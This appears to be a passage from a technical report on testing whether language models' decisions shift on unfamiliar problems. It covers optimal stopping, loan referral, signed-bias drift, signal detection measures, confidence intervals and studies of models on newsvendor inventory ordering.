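New values can fall inside or outside the range used in fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning set contains searches for the single best among 20 to 100 candidates, and searches for any of the best three among 20. Searching for the single best among 60 candidates (optimal cutoff 22) is then *interpolation*, and searching for the single best among 500 (optimal cutoff 184) is *extrapolation*. Searching for any of the best three among 100 is a new combination of familiar values, termed *combinatorial interpolation* in the 2021 survey.

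These tests detect different shortcuts. A model that had memorised a few cutoffs and estimated the ones in between would do well with 60 candidates but might fail with 500. A model that had learned a separate rule for each goal could search for the single best candidate well at both lengths, but still fail to adjust for length when searching for one of the best three.

According to the survey, interpolation along an ordered scale, such as the number of candidates, should be easiest, followed by new combinations, extrapolation along an ordered scale, and entirely new categories. This ranking is for standard reinforcement learning, and it need not hold for a language model that has learned the formula, which applies to 500 candidates as well as to 60. If two features never vary together in training, the model has little reason to learn that they can vary independently, so the tester should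 record which combinations appeared in training as well as the range of each feature.

### Matching the two sets

The ID and OOD sets should differ as little as possible apart from the chosen feature, because any other difference could also explain a change in errors.

The share of cases in which each action is right is easy to match between the ID and OOD sets. If accepting is right in half of the ID cases and 90% of the OOD cases, a model that always accepts will go from 50% to 90% accuracy without any skill. In the secretary table, each action is right in half of the cases in both sets.

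Cases should also be about equally far from the *decision boundary*, the point at which two actions are equally good. The 3rd candidate of 20 and the 15th of 100 make a good pair because accepting either would lower the chance of success by 22 or 23 percentage points. The 37th of 100 would be a poor match for the 3rd of 20. Accepting that candidate is a mistake, but it lowers the chance of success by only about 0.1 points, which is too little to draw conclusions from.

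When the stakes change, it may be impossible to match every measure of distance from the threshold. With a $500 loss, an applicant who has a 97% chance of repaying is 7 percentage points above the 90% threshold, and approving the loan saves $35 compared with referring it. With a $5,000 loss, the threshold is 99%, so nobody can be 7 points above it. An applicant with a 99.7% chance of repaying has the same $35 margin but is only 0.7 points above the threshold. The tester has to choose a measure and report it. The dollar margin suits a study of costly mistakes, while the probability gap is better for testing whether the model can tell the cases apart.

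Longer searches also tend to make longer prompts. A transcript of 100 interviews is about five times as long as a transcript of 20, and a model might lose track. The one-decision question avoids this because it is the same length in both sets, but it doesn't test whether the model can follow a long search. The answer format should also stay the same, because asking for a number to skip in one set and a choice between "accept" and "continue" in the other would give the model two different tasks.

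Difficulty is the hardest thing to match because it can't be determined from the settings alone. Running the original model on both sets gives some idea of it. Instances on which the rules agree also help. For example, when a new best candidate appears 60th of 100, both "skip 7" and "skip 37%" lead to accepting. A model that gets these cases wrong is having trouble with long searches in general, so its errors on the 15th candidate, where the rules disagree, are weak evidence that it memorised the number 7.

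Size can also distort comparisons of variety. Müller and colleagues compared puzzles only with others of the same size, because a tower of 20 blocks differs greatly from a tower of 10 on most measures even though the structure is the same.

### One change at a time, then combinations

If a tester changes everything at once to save time and the model then makes mistakes, the tester cannot tell which change caused them. Two changes can even hide each other's effects, if one makes the model act too early and the other too late.

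It is better to start from the ID set and change one feature at a time. With six features that each have one new value, this takes seven sets including the original, whereas testing every combination would take 64. The tester can then cross the features that mattered, along with any that might plausibly interact. These are the best cutoffs when the number of candidates and the payoff both vary:

| | Only the best candidate counts | Any of the best three counts |
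|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 7 | 5 |
| 100 candidates | 37 | 26 |

A model might have the right cutoffs for choosing the single best candidate, but have learned to skip two fewer candidates when any of the best three will do. It would get the cutoffs of 7, 37 and 5 right, and so pass both tests that change one feature. When both features change, it would skip 35 candidates instead of the correct 26. Only the test that changes both would show that the model subtracts a fixed number when it should scale the cutoff.

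The combined test would not be enough by itself either. A model that skipped 35 candidates in that test might have made this mistake, or it might have ignored the payoff and always skipped 35% of the candidates. The results for 20 candidates distinguish the two explanations, because a model that always skips 35% would skip 7 when the correct number is 5.

### LatentGym: games with a hidden pattern

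*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) presents seven text games with settings of this kind. A model typically plays ten rounds of one game, and the rounds share a hidden pattern, called a *latent*. In one version of number guessing, the model has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. The answer is always either 137 or 793, but nobody tells the model this. Halving the range is a sensible way to play the first round. By the tenth, a model that has noticed the pattern should open with one of those two numbers, so its first guess shows whether it is using what it learned.

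The researchers can separately choose the game, the latent, the number of rounds, how much the prompt reveals about the pattern, and whether the model sees the right answer after each round. They can also make each round harder by widening the range of possible numbers, or make the pattern harder to find by enlarging the hidden set. The pattern also has to help enough to be worth finding. For example, knowing that the answer is one of ten numbers helps much less when the range is 1–100 than when it is 1–1,000.

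Hiding the pattern does not have to violate Irpan and Song's principle, because the model can use its history. But the best decision in each round has to be based on what the model could have worked out by then. Counting a first-round guess of 500 as an error would be unfair.

Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three latents per game and tested it on another that they had held out. These are its average total rewards over ten rounds:

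| Game | Before training: familiar latents | Before training: held-out latent | After training: familiar latents | After training: held-out latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 2.82 | 5.78 | 6.11 |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.54 | 6.48 | 6.84 |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 4.33 | 7.60 | 4.31 |

Being able to control a game's settings did not ensure that the familiar and held-out versions were equally hard. The held-out version of Hangman was much easier than the familiar ones even before training, so the model's slightly better performance on it after training does not show that it generalised well. Training improved performance by 1.3 points on the held-out version, compared with 3.0 on the familiar ones. In the secretary game, none of the gain carried over. The paper gives two different accounts of which secretary latent the researchers held out, so it is hard to say what rule the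 model had learned instead.

Comparing a trained model with a known good strategy can reveal shortcomings that a comparison with the untrained model would miss. In the held-out version of number guessing, all the answers lay within a stretch of 100 numbers. A player who ignored this and repeatedly halved the full range would need at most ten guesses per round, earning at least 0.8 points each time, or 8 in total. The trained model scored more than twice as high as the untrained model but still did worse than this simple method.

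LatentGym's secretary game also differs from the classic one. The model sees each candidate's score and gets partial credit for a good candidate who is not the best, so the classic rule of skipping the first 7 of 20 candidates is not optimal. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a first candidate with 0.99 would have an 83% chance of being the best of the 20, and the model should accept that candidate at once. Testers who borrow a familiar problem should recalculate the optimum for the exact version they use.

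The researchers also trained models with either a hint or a full description of the pattern, and with or without the right answer after each round, then tested each model under all four combinations. On average, the type of prompt used in training made little difference. But models trained with full descriptions scored 0.36 points higher when tested with a full description than with a hint, while models trained with hints did about equally well with both. Averaging over the test conditions would have hidden this difference.

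### Checklist

Before running the test:

1. Calculate the best decision for every instance, and state any limits on the rules considered.
2. Confirm that the candidate rules agree on the ID set and that some OOD instance separates each pair.
3. Include cases in which the shortcut would make the model act too early and cases in which it would make it act too late.
4. Put everything that affects the best decision in the prompt or in the history the model can see.
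5. Compare the sets on difficulty, the share of cases that call for each action, distance from the boundary, prompt length and answer format.
6. Change one feature at a time before testing combinations.
7. Keep training and test cases apart, and save the generator's settings with each instance.

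## Measuring signed bias and its drift

Signed bias compares the model's decision on each problem, *a*, with the optimal decision, *a*\*. When the decision is a quantity, such as how many candidates to skip, the formula is

*B* = mean(*a* − *a*\*)

For a yes/no action, the tester counts acting as 1 and holding back as 0. The same formula then becomes

*B* = (share of cases in which the model acts) − (share of cases in which acting is optimal).

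Suppose referral counts as the action at the loan desk. An assistant that refers 45% of applications when 40% should be referred has a bias of +5 percentage points. If approval counted as the action, the same assistant would have a bias of −5 points.

Two comparisons between the sets follow:

Drift = *B*(OOD) − *B*(ID)

Change in magnitude = |*B*(OOD)| − |*B*(ID)|

The sign of the drift gives the direction in which the bias moved. Whether the bias also got larger depends on where it started:

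| Bias on the ID set | Drift | Bias on the OOD set | Is the OOD bias larger in size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (acts too often) | Positive | More positive | Always |
| Positive (acts too often) | Negative | Smaller, zero or negative | Only if the drift is more than twice the size of the ID bias |
| Negative (acts too rarely) | Positive | Smaller in size, zero or positive | Only if the drift is more than twice the size of the ID bias |
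| Negative (acts too rarely) | Negative | More negative | Always |

A large drift can reverse the sign of the bias. An assistant with a bias of +5 points on familiar applications and a drift of −15 has a bias of −10 on unfamiliar ones, so it goes from too cautious to too bold and its bias doubles in size. If the ID bias is zero, the drift equals the OOD bias.

### Errors that cancel

Signed bias is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The credit-score rule, which refers everyone below 680, gets all three unfamiliar applications from the loan desk wrong:

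| Application | Best action | Score rule | Error (referral = 1) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, 95% likely to repay | approve | refer | +1 | $25 |
| Applicant who has just lost a job, 80% | refer | approve | −1 | $50 |
| Much larger loan, 97% | refer | approve | −1 | $100 |
| Average | | | −0.33 | $58 |

The error rate here is 100%, but a bias of −33 points looks like a moderate lean towards approval. With only the first two applications, the bias would be zero. The tester should therefore also report the average regret and the average size of the error, which for yes/no actions is the error rate. Error sizes have to be calculated for each decision before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. For example, a model that skips 27 candidates in one run and 47 in the next, when 37 is best, has no bias but is off by 10 each time.

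The units matter too when the two sets allow different ranges of decisions. Take the model that memorised "skip 7" and test it on one search with 10 candidates and one with 100:

| Candidates | Best number to skip | Error | Error as a share of candidates | Chance of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | +4 | +40% | 13 points |
| 100 | 37 | −30 | −30% | 18 points |
| Average | | −13 | +5% | 16 points |

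The model skips far too few candidates in raw numbers, but slightly too many as a share of the search. Dividing by the range of possible decisions makes sense when the range differs between the sets and the question is which rule the model follows. The range should come from the problem, because the largest decision the model made would depend on the model. Raw units are better when each unit of error costs about the same, as with unsold goods. Bias in yes/no actions doesn't need dividing, because it already lies between −100 and +100 percentage points.

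### Other measures called drift

Engineers already use "bias drift" in another sense. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes a tool that monitors whether a deployed model has become unfair as live data depart from the training data. The operator chooses a fairness measure and an allowed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. The tool recalculates the measure on each batch of data, such as two days' worth, and raises an alert only if the whole confidence interval falls outside the range. A loan assistant could trigger an alert even if it referred the right number of people overall.

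The established measure closest to the drift defined above is the "ID-OOD performance gap", which *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the difference in performance between the two sets. This gap doesn't show which way an assistant's decisions shift, so an assistant that starts to refer everyone and one that starts to approve everyone could have the same gap.

Elsewhere, "drift" often means change over time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses it for changes in a model's stable tendencies after an update or fine-tuning. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved over seven weeks under an unchanged model name. Someone who ran the ID set in June and the OOD set in August could mistake such a change for an effect of unfamiliar problems, so mixing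 the two sets and running them together is safer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also applies the word to differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, which this report treats as noise.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer because it calculates a difference. Its "tool-drift" is the rate of degraded tool use when an agent's memory contains biased material, minus the rate with neutral memory. However, both rates measure how often tool use degrades, so this measure doesn't show the direction of error either.

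Readers are most likely to confuse a negative bias drift with "negative drift" as defined in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which measures correct answers lost. A negative bias drift means that decisions moved downwards, or towards holding back, and this may even make them better. *The Wording Effect* tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on maths and general-knowledge problems in their original wording, and then in about 20 rewordings each that kept the same answer. Negative drift occurs when a model gets the original right and a rewording wrong, and the headline rate is the share of *all* problems on which this happens at least once. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems as first worded but got only 38.2% of them right in every wording, so its negative drift was 55.2%. As a share of the problems it first got right, the loss is 59%.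 A single wrong answer among the 20 or so rewordings is enough to count, so the rate would rise if the researchers tried more of them.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An assistant may refer fewer of the risky applicants in an unfamiliar set because it can no longer recognise them, or because it recognises them as well as before but requires stronger evidence to refer anyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes these two possibilities.

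It starts from two rates. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of cases calling for action in which the model acts. The *false-alarm rate*, *FA*, is the share of cases not calling for action in which it acts anyway. The theory assumes that every case gives the model some amount of evidence for acting, that this evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of case, and that the model acts whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them:

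*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to act. These invented results show two assistants that performed identically on the ID set and then lost the same number of hits:

| Test | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* | Signed bias, if half the cases call for referral |
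|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, both assistants | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| OOD, first assistant | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | −12 points |
| OOD, second assistant | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The first assistant still tells the applicants apart as well as before, but it has become more reluctant to refer. Signed bias detects this change, and a lower threshold would correct it. The second assistant has lost half of its sensitivity. Signed bias does not detect this loss, and no change of threshold would reverse it.

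Signed bias also depends on the mix of cases. If a share *q* of cases calls for action, then *B* = (1 − *q*) × *FA* − *q* × (1 − *H*), so *B* can drift when *q* changes even if *FA* and *H* stay the same.

Sensitivity can fall below zero when the evidence points the wrong way. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small open models to tell German texts by humans from texts by AI. On newspaper articles held out from training, the probes had a median *d*′ of 2.66. On short chat messages, the news-trained probes for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 ranked the texts the wrong way round, with *d*′ around −0.5. Some features that marked AI writing in the news apparently marked human writing in the chats. A shortcut whose cue reverses in the OOD set would also produce a negative *d*′, but a stricter or looser threshold could not.

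A criterion of zero is not always best. If the evidence fits the theory's assumptions, the optimal criterion is

*c*\* = (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

When *d*′ = 2, both kinds of case are equally common and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, *c*\* is −0.55. If the stakes differ between the ID and OOD sets, a good decision-maker may need to shift *c*, so the tester should compare the shift in *c* with the shift in *c*\*.

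The mix of easy and hard cases can also move *c*. Suppose an assistant refers every applicant whose risk of default it judges to be above 10%. If the safe applicants in the OOD set have risks closer to 10% than those in the ID set, the assistant will refer more of them by mistake, and *c* will fall even though the assistant's threshold has not moved. For this reason, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* against comparing *c* across benchmarks with plain yes/no labels.

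Their alternative is to calculate how strong the case for acting is in each problem. Their test, FLIPACT, asks whether a tool would help in a given situation. A humidifier improves a very dry room by two steps, so it scores +2, and in a dangerously wet room it scores −2. They then fit a curve to the rate at which a model answers "yes":

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*s* − *τ*)))

where *s* is the score (the symbols *k* and *s* replace the paper's own). The steepness *k* measures sensitivity, and *τ* is the score at which the curve reaches 50%. A tester with a generator can do the same at the loan desk by using the dollars saved by referral as the score. If *τ* is $0 on the ID set and $40 on the OOD set, the assistant has begun to pass up referrals worth less than $40, and easier or harder applicants are a much less likely explanation.

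The fit needs checking against the raw rates. For 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined curves, the fitted curve crossed 50% but the model's actual rate of "yes" answers never did. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of *τ*.

### What moves the criterion in language models

When tested on FLIPACT without extended reasoning, 18 of those 21 models were too reluctant to act. Part of this came from a bias towards answering "no". To measure that bias, Dong and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. The bias explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance in four of the 16 models tested this way, while the other twelve were still reluctant once it was accounted for. A tester who finds a negative drift in yes/no answers should try the same reversal before concluding that the model has become more cautious.

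A model's criterion on one task also poorly predicts its criterion on another. Across 18 open models, the correlation between the criterion on FLIPACT and the criterion on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool, was −0.01. We should therefore expect some change in *c* whenever the OOD set is a different kind of task, even if the model isn't using a shortcut.

The instructions given with a problem can shift a model's bias much more than its sensitivity. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A hit was refusing an unsafe request and a false alarm was refusing a safe one. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed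 answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8% of that in sensitivity (*d*′). Making the instructions more explicit lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed *d*′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41.

The evidence is weaker for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. A hit rate of 100%, which is more likely in a small sample, makes *d*′ infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the usual correction, which adds half a hit and half a miss, as well as half a false alarm and half a correct rejection. With 15 unsafe requests, a perfect record becomes 15.5 out of 16, or 97%. The corrected *d*′ depends partly on the number of requests, so the ID and OOD sets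 should have similar numbers of each kind of case.

Laubrock tried to shift the criterion of models judging whether texts were written by AI, by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were. The study tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changed *c* by 1.19 on average and *d*′ by 0.14. Just swapping the order of the two possible answers changed *c* by 0.78. Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so anyone comparing two sets should keep the instructions and answer options the same, and average over both orders.

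Moving the criterion was the right response to the new percentages, but few of the models moved it by the right amount. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by 2.77. The models without assistant training shifted theirs by only 6–51% of that amount, while five of the six assistants shifted theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. A test that checked only the direction of the shift would have missed these errors.

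Asking a model to write something after its decision can also shift the decision. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models which of a user's stored preferences were relevant to a request. On one benchmark, Ministral-3-8B correctly set aside 84% of the irrelevant preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write a reply afterwards. In further tests with closely matched prompts, on four models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, merely mentioning a later reply made the models more inclined to use a preference, though they largely kept their ability to tell relevant preferences from irrelevant ones. Matching the answer format therefore includes matching any explanation the model must write after its decision.

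Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, affects sensitivity as well as the criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions at seven temperatures. Sensitivity was how well the probability a model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity improved and the criterion shifted, but accuracy fell, in one model from 59% to 34%. The added randomness changed which answers the models gave, and therefore which answers were being sorted into right and wrong, but it did not make the models know more.

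Cacioli also found that the two bell curves had different widths in every condition. When the widths differ, changing the threshold alone can alter *d*′. A safer measure of sensitivity is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case that calls for action scores higher than one that does not. It requires a graded score, such as the difference in log-probability between "refer" and "approve", which Jang and colleagues used for this reason. If a model returns only its decision, *d*′ and *c* are still useful summaries, but small differences in them deserve little weight.

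Another setting to hold constant is whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved no worse after training on 75% harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

### Putting an interval on the drift

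A measured drift has two sources of noise. The model may answer the same problem differently next time, and a different sample of problems would have given a different average. Repeating each problem reduces only the first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

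Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier answers because it can change the quantity being measured. Miller imagines questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to one, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to 75%.

If the ID and OOD sets contain unrelated problems, the standard error of the drift is

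SE(drift) = √[SE(ID)² + SE(OOD)²]

and the 95% interval is the drift plus or minus 1.96 times this. Suppose the ID bias is +4 points with a standard error of 3, and the OOD bias is −6 with a standard error of 4. Neither differs clearly from zero. Yet the drift is −10 with a standard error of 5, and its interval runs from −19.8 to −0.2. The opposite also happens: one bias can be clearly different from zero and the other not, without good evidence that they differ from each other. Only an interval on the drift itself settles the matter.

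Such tests need many problems. If a model gets 20% of yes/no decisions wrong in each set, with little bias either way, 200 problems per set give an interval of about ±9 points for the change in bias between sets. Narrowing it to ±3 points takes about 1,700 problems per set.

Pairing ID and OOD problems can make the estimate of drift more precise. A tester can give the same applicant a $500 loss in the ID set and a $5,000 loss in the OOD set, calculate the change in error for each applicant, and take the standard error of those changes. If the errors in the example above had a correlation of 0.5 across applicants, the standard error of the drift would fall from 5 points to 3.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the possible gain by comparing two models on 164 programming problems. The models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant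 without pairing, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated answers. Unrelated ID and OOD problems can't be paired this way, so extra answers per problem will usually help less than they do with paired problems.

Versions of the same problem are not independent evidence. Ten rewordings of one loan application, each answered five times, make 50 rows of data but still only one applicant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups for this reason. Ignoring the groups can make results look far more precise than they are: on one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The *bootstrap* deals with this by simulating new samples from the data:

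1. Draw source cases at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all versions and repeated answers of each case together.
2. Recalculate the bias on both sets, and subtract to get the drift. If the sets are paired, use the same draw for both.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times or so, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the drifts.

The same procedure gives intervals for changes in regret, *d*′ and *c*, but it can't make up for a shortage of source cases. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, which limits the precision of any estimate from them.

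The change in magnitude needs extra care because noise inflates absolute values. A model with no bias will show an average |*B*| of about 0.8 standard errors. If the standard error is 3 points on the ID set and 6 on a smaller OOD set, this model's bias will appear to grow by about 2.4 points from noise alone. Using sets of similar size and noisiness avoids most of this false increase.

Before treating a small drift as real, the tester can check what the procedure returns when nothing has changed. Kaplan does this by sampling the same model twice on the same questions, which should give a difference of zero. For bias drift, comparing two separate samples of *familiar* problems is a better check because it also includes the noise from the choice of problems. Kaplan also states how large a change could have gone undetected. An interval of −4 to +5 points is more useful than "no significant drift"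 because a bank can decide whether it could accept a shift of 5 points.

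## Inferring the rule from the pattern of errors in stock ordering

Measuring a drift precisely is not enough to identify the rule that produced it, so it helps to list the rules a model might follow, calculate the drift each would produce, and compare these predictions with the data. Stock ordering suits this approach because the best order is easy to calculate and researchers have studied people's ordering mistakes for decades.

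### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor has to decide how many magazines to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Each magazine the vendor could have sold but did not order costs *c*<sub>u</sub>, the profit on one sale. Each unsold magazine costs *c*<sub>o</sub>, the price the vendor paid for it.

Suppose the vendor plans to buy *q* magazines and considers one more. Let *F*(*q*) be the chance that demand is *q* or less. The extra magazine then sells with probability 1 − *F*(*q*), so it is worth buying as long as

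*c*<sub>u</sub> × [1 − *F*(*q*)] > *c*<sub>o</sub> × *F*(*q*).

As *q* grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. At the best order, *q*\*, the two sides are equal, which gives

*F*(*q*\*) = *c*<sub>u</sub> / (*c*<sub>u</sub> + *c*<sub>o</sub>).

The fraction on the right is the *critical ratio*. If a magazine costs $2.50 and sells for $10, *c*<sub>u</sub> is $7.50, *c*<sub>o</sub> is $2.50 and the ratio is 0.75. The vendor should therefore buy enough to meet all demand 75% of the time. When demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, the best order is 225 magazines. If they cost $7.50 each instead, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

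People typically order too little when the ratio is high and too much when it is low. One explanation is *anchoring on the mean*: they start from average demand and don't adjust far enough. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, a set of inventory tests for language models, write this rule as

*q* = μ + α′(*q*\* − μ),

where μ is average demand and α′ is the share of the distance to the best order that the decision-maker covers.

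### How an unchanged rule produces drift

Subtracting *q*\* from both sides gives the signed bias, (1 − α′)(μ − *q*\*). If the critical ratio changes and demand doesn't, the drift is therefore −(1 − α′) times the change in the best order. Take an invented model that starts at the mean of 150 and moves 40% of the way to the best order. Magazines always sell for $10, and only their cost changes:

| Test | Critical ratio | Best order | Model's order | Signed bias | Expected profit lost |
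|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low margin, ID | 0.25 | 75 | 120 | +45 | $33.75 |
| Low margin, OOD | 0.40 | 120 | 138 | +18 | $5.40 |
| High margin, ID | 0.75 | 225 | 180 | −45 | $33.75 |
| High margin, OOD | 0.90 | 270 | 198 | −72 | $86.40 |

The drift is −27 in both cases, because the best order rises by 45 and the model's order rises by only 18. The model followed the same rule throughout, but a tester who ran only the low-margin test would see the bias shrink and might conclude that the model does better on unfamiliar problems. Running only the high-margin test might lead to the opposite conclusion, because the loss more than doubles there.

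Other rules can match this model perfectly on the ID set and still predict a different drift. All four of these lead to an order of 120 when the ratio is 0.25:

| Rule | Order at 0.25 | Order at 0.40 | OOD bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the mean and move 40% of the way | 120 | 138 | +18 | −27 |
| Always order 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | −45 |
| Order 45 more than the best quantity | 120 | 165 | +45 | 0 |
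| Order 60% more than the best quantity | 120 | 192 | +72 | +27 |

The second rule has no OOD bias, but only because the best order happens to be 120. The third has no drift, though it still orders 45 too many magazines.

A second change can distinguish rules that the first does not. If demand moves from 0–300 to 300–600 while the ratio stays at 0.25, the mean and the best order both rise by 300. The anchoring rule therefore predicts no drift, while "always order 120" predicts a drift of −300.

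Different rules can produce the same average bias as each other at every ratio, as long as demand keeps the same range. With demand from 0 to 300, a vendor who always orders 150 and one who orders whatever customers wanted yesterday will both average 150 in the long run. A tester needs the sequence of orders to detect the second habit, called *demand chasing*, by checking whether each order correlates with the previous day's demand.

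### What GPT-4 and other models ordered

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. An item sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, which makes the ratio 0.75 or 0.25. Demand was uniform between 1 and 300. Each test lasted 15 rounds, with feedback on demand and profit after each, and the researchers repeated it with ten sequences of demand. These were the average orders:

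| | High margin (best order 225) | Low margin (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |

All three models ordered too little at the high margin and too much at the low one. Caution alone can't explain this pattern, because a vendor who mainly feared unsold stock would order too little at both margins.

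The errors are in the direction that anchoring on the mean predicts, but their sizes don't fit the rule. At the low margin, all three models ordered more than the mean of 150, when they should have ordered less. No value of α′ between 0 and 1 can produce that. GPT-4's order rose by only 7 when the best order rose by 150, so "order about 180 whatever the margin" describes its orders better than partial adjustment does.

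In the study's headline comparison, GPT-4 overordered by 70% more than people did at the low margin, but the human figure seems to come only from people who saw the high margin first. Other scores in the study imply that people who saw the low margin first ordered about 170, which is close to what the models ordered.

To test whether attitudes to risk caused the errors, Liu and colleagues moved demand to 901–1,200, where no order within the range could lose money overall. GPT-4o then came within about 1 unit of the best order, and GPT-4 within 15. LLaMA-8B still ordered 123 units too few when the margin was high and demand was uniform. The researchers take the remaining errors as evidence against risk attitudes as the explanation. However, this prompt also included the formula for the best order, which was missing from the first version and may well account for most of the improvement.

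AIM-Bench covers five other model versions and reports an anchoring factor, 1 − α′, which is 0 for a model that orders the best quantity and 1 for a model that orders the mean. In a high-margin test, GPT-4.1 had a factor of 0.405, and GPT-4o had factors of 1 and 0.925 under profit and cost framings of the problem. DeepSeek-V3 had a factor of 1.375, meaning it ordered less than the mean when it should have ordered more. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring.

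These factors come from a single margin, so they can't show whether a model adjusts partway or always orders about the same amount. They also depend on the prompt. One that encouraged slower, more reflective thinking cut Qwen-2.5-72B's factor from 0.70 to 0.255 in the profit framing.

Good performance in the newsvendor problem did not carry over to other inventory tasks either. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the worst result of the five models in the beer game, a simulated supply chain in which small changes in customer demand can cause large swings in orders further up the chain.

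The two studies' results on demand chasing differ. Liu and colleagues found that after the largest forecasting errors in one uniform-demand condition, GPT-4o moved its next order towards the last demand every time, while people did so 17% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that models chased demand much less than people. The results could both be right because Liu and colleagues counted how often orders moved towards the last demand, however small the move, while Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between orders and previous demand.

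### Newer models on InventoryBench

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, introduced InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 problems in which stock carries over between periods, demand may shift, and deliveries may arrive late or never. The problems use critical ratios of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. As the ratio rises, running out becomes relatively more expensive, so a good decision-maker should end more periods with stock left over. This table shows how often that happened with Gemini 3 Flash and a standard ordering formula from operations research:

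| Who sets the order | Ratio 0.50 | Ratio 0.80 | Ratio 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Formula, using Gemini's forecasts | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Gemini, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

Delivery delays prevent any method from matching the ratio exactly, so it is more useful to compare how much the share changes in each row. The formula's share rose by 13 percentage points and Gemini's by 3. Like GPT-4 in the simpler problem, Gemini kept a fairly high level of stock regardless of the cost of running out.

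Even so, Gemini scored higher than the formula overall, averaging 0.494 compared with 0.445 (1 would mean meeting all demand with no leftover stock). It was better at detecting lost deliveries and changes in demand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model responds to the critical ratio.

The evidence on the latest models doesn't settle whether they share this weakness. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 60 randomly chosen InventoryBench problems and let it see the formula's recommendation. Opus scored 0.560, while a policy solved in advance scored 0.598 without using a language model. These scores measure reward, so they can't show whether Opus ordered too much or too little.

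Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect anchoring in newer models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports clear anchoring in ten models, including Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second, "passive" condition, nine of the ten showed no clear anchoring, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

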